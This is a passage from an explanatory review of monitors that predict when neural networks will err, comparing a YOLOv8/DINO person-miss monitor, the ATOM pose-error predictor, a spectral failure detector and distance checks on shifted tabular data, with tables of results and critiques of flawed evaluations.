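If the classifier's features leave out a detail that would reveal an error, the features of a model trained on other data may still include it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this idea with YOLOv8, an object detector, and DINO, a general image model trained on unlabelled images. Their monitor predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed any person in an image, which could be useful in a driving system.

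The monitor converts YOLOv8's hidden-layer values and DINO's summary of the image into two vectors of 64 numbers each. It trains on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 found everyone, and learns to make the two vectors point in similar directions when YOLOv8 did. A low cosine similarity between them signals a likely miss. The researchers set the threshold to reject 5% of the safe images in familiar validation data, and kept it unchanged for six unfamiliar kinds of image.

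The table shows what share of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 found. The distance check measures how far an image's YOLOv8 features are from those of safe training images.

| Images | No monitor | Distance check | Monitor with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
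| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Average of the unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, the monitor cut the share of people YOLOv8 missed from 35.7% to 15.5%. On unfamiliar images it helped much less, and YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results.

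The monitor's ranking carried over to unfamiliar photographs better than its threshold did. Its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 92.9% on familiar photographs and 80.3% on unfamiliar ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the failures, but choosing it would have required labelled unfamiliar images.

The distance check shows the opposite pattern. Its AUROC was only 54.3% on familiar photographs, where most failures occur on ordinary-looking images, but 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, where the classifier is more likely to fail on unusual images. The check used no examples of failure, yet its average in the table is only 1.4 points below that of the monitor with DINO.

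### Training on altered examples

Another remedy is to create unfamiliar examples and include them in training. *Online Monitoring for Neural Network Based Monocular Pedestrian Pose Estimation* (Gupta and Carlone, 2020) does this for a network that builds a 3D model of a person from one photograph. Its error predictor, ATOM, predicts several measures of error from the photograph, the outline of the estimated body and the positions of the body's joints.

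During training, Gupta and Carlone randomly changed some of the estimated bodies. They knew the correct pose, so they could compute the true error of each altered body and create as many examples of bad estimates as they wanted. Although the method's full name is "Adversarially-Trained Online Monitor", the alterations were random noise, not chosen by an adversary.

PedX is a set of street scenes left out of ATOM's training. On these scenes, the correlation between predicted and true overlap with the person's outline was 0.75 with the altered examples and 0.46 without them. The altered examples helped less on familiar sports photographs, where the correlation was 0.85 with them and 0.69 without.

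Mask R-CNN, an outside network that outlines people and other objects, did even better on PedX by this measure. Comparing its outline with that of the estimated body gave a correlation of 0.80. But ATOM was better at finding the worst cases. After each monitor discarded the 20% of estimates it rated worst, the lowest remaining overlap on PedX more than doubled with ATOM but did not change with Mask R-CNN.

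This trick suits tasks with complicated outputs, because each altered body is a new example of a plausible mistake. A classifier's mistakes are less varied. Replacing "bear" with "ape" on a photograph of a bear would teach the error predictor to check whether a label fits an image, which is close to training a second classifier. It also wouldn't add any unfamiliar photographs to the training data.

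Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained an error detector that analyses how a network's internal values change from layer to layer, treating them like a sound signal. Training began with ordinary errors from a CIFAR-10 classifier, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally images altered to fool the classifier. Arunan tested the detector only on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, so the study doesn't show whether training on the altered images helped with unfamiliar data.

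The results have other problems. The average AUROC was 79.0%, but the three training runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one learned nothing useful. Softmax confidence scored only 50.5%, whereas other studies found more than 90% on the same dataset, which suggests an error in the evaluation. Both the training and test errors came from the validation set, and any overlap between them would inflate the detector's score. The signal that motivated the method was only 1.9% higher for wrong answers, which would give an AUROC of about 54% on its own.

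### A distance check beside the error predictor

A distance check measures how unlike the training data an input is. It can run alongside an error predictor and flag inputs where the predicted loss is an extrapolation. Its main weakness is that it also flags unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well.

The tabular study shows how often this can happen. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other monitors on 14 datasets, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Each monitor had a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar batches. Averaging the published results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives these alarm rates:

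| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training rows | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusted for the spread of the data) | 64% | 87% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The nearest-row distance detected shifts in the data, but it raised an alarm as often for harmless shifts as for harmful ones. Softmax confidence, averaged over a batch, detected as many harmful shifts as the better version of CALD, with somewhat more false alarms. The comparison gives CALD an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew had shifted.

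A combined rule raised an alarm only if CALD detected a shift and the model's average confidence had dropped. With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, the share of harmless batches without an alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. However, the rule would raise no alarm if the model started making more errors but stayed confident.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a similar combination, called PAGER, for networks that predict numbers. PAGER adds a second score to the usual uncertainty estimate because low uncertainty does not always mean low risk.

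The best way to combine the checks depends on which failure the user most wants to avoid. Refusing an answer only when both the distance and the predicted loss are high avoids many unnecessary refusals, but it accepts the answer for a new kind of lesion if the predicted loss is low. Refusing when either is high can catch that lesion. However, if each check wrongly refuses 5% of correct answers on familiar data, this rule refuses between 5% and 10% of them, and many more when the data change harmlessly.
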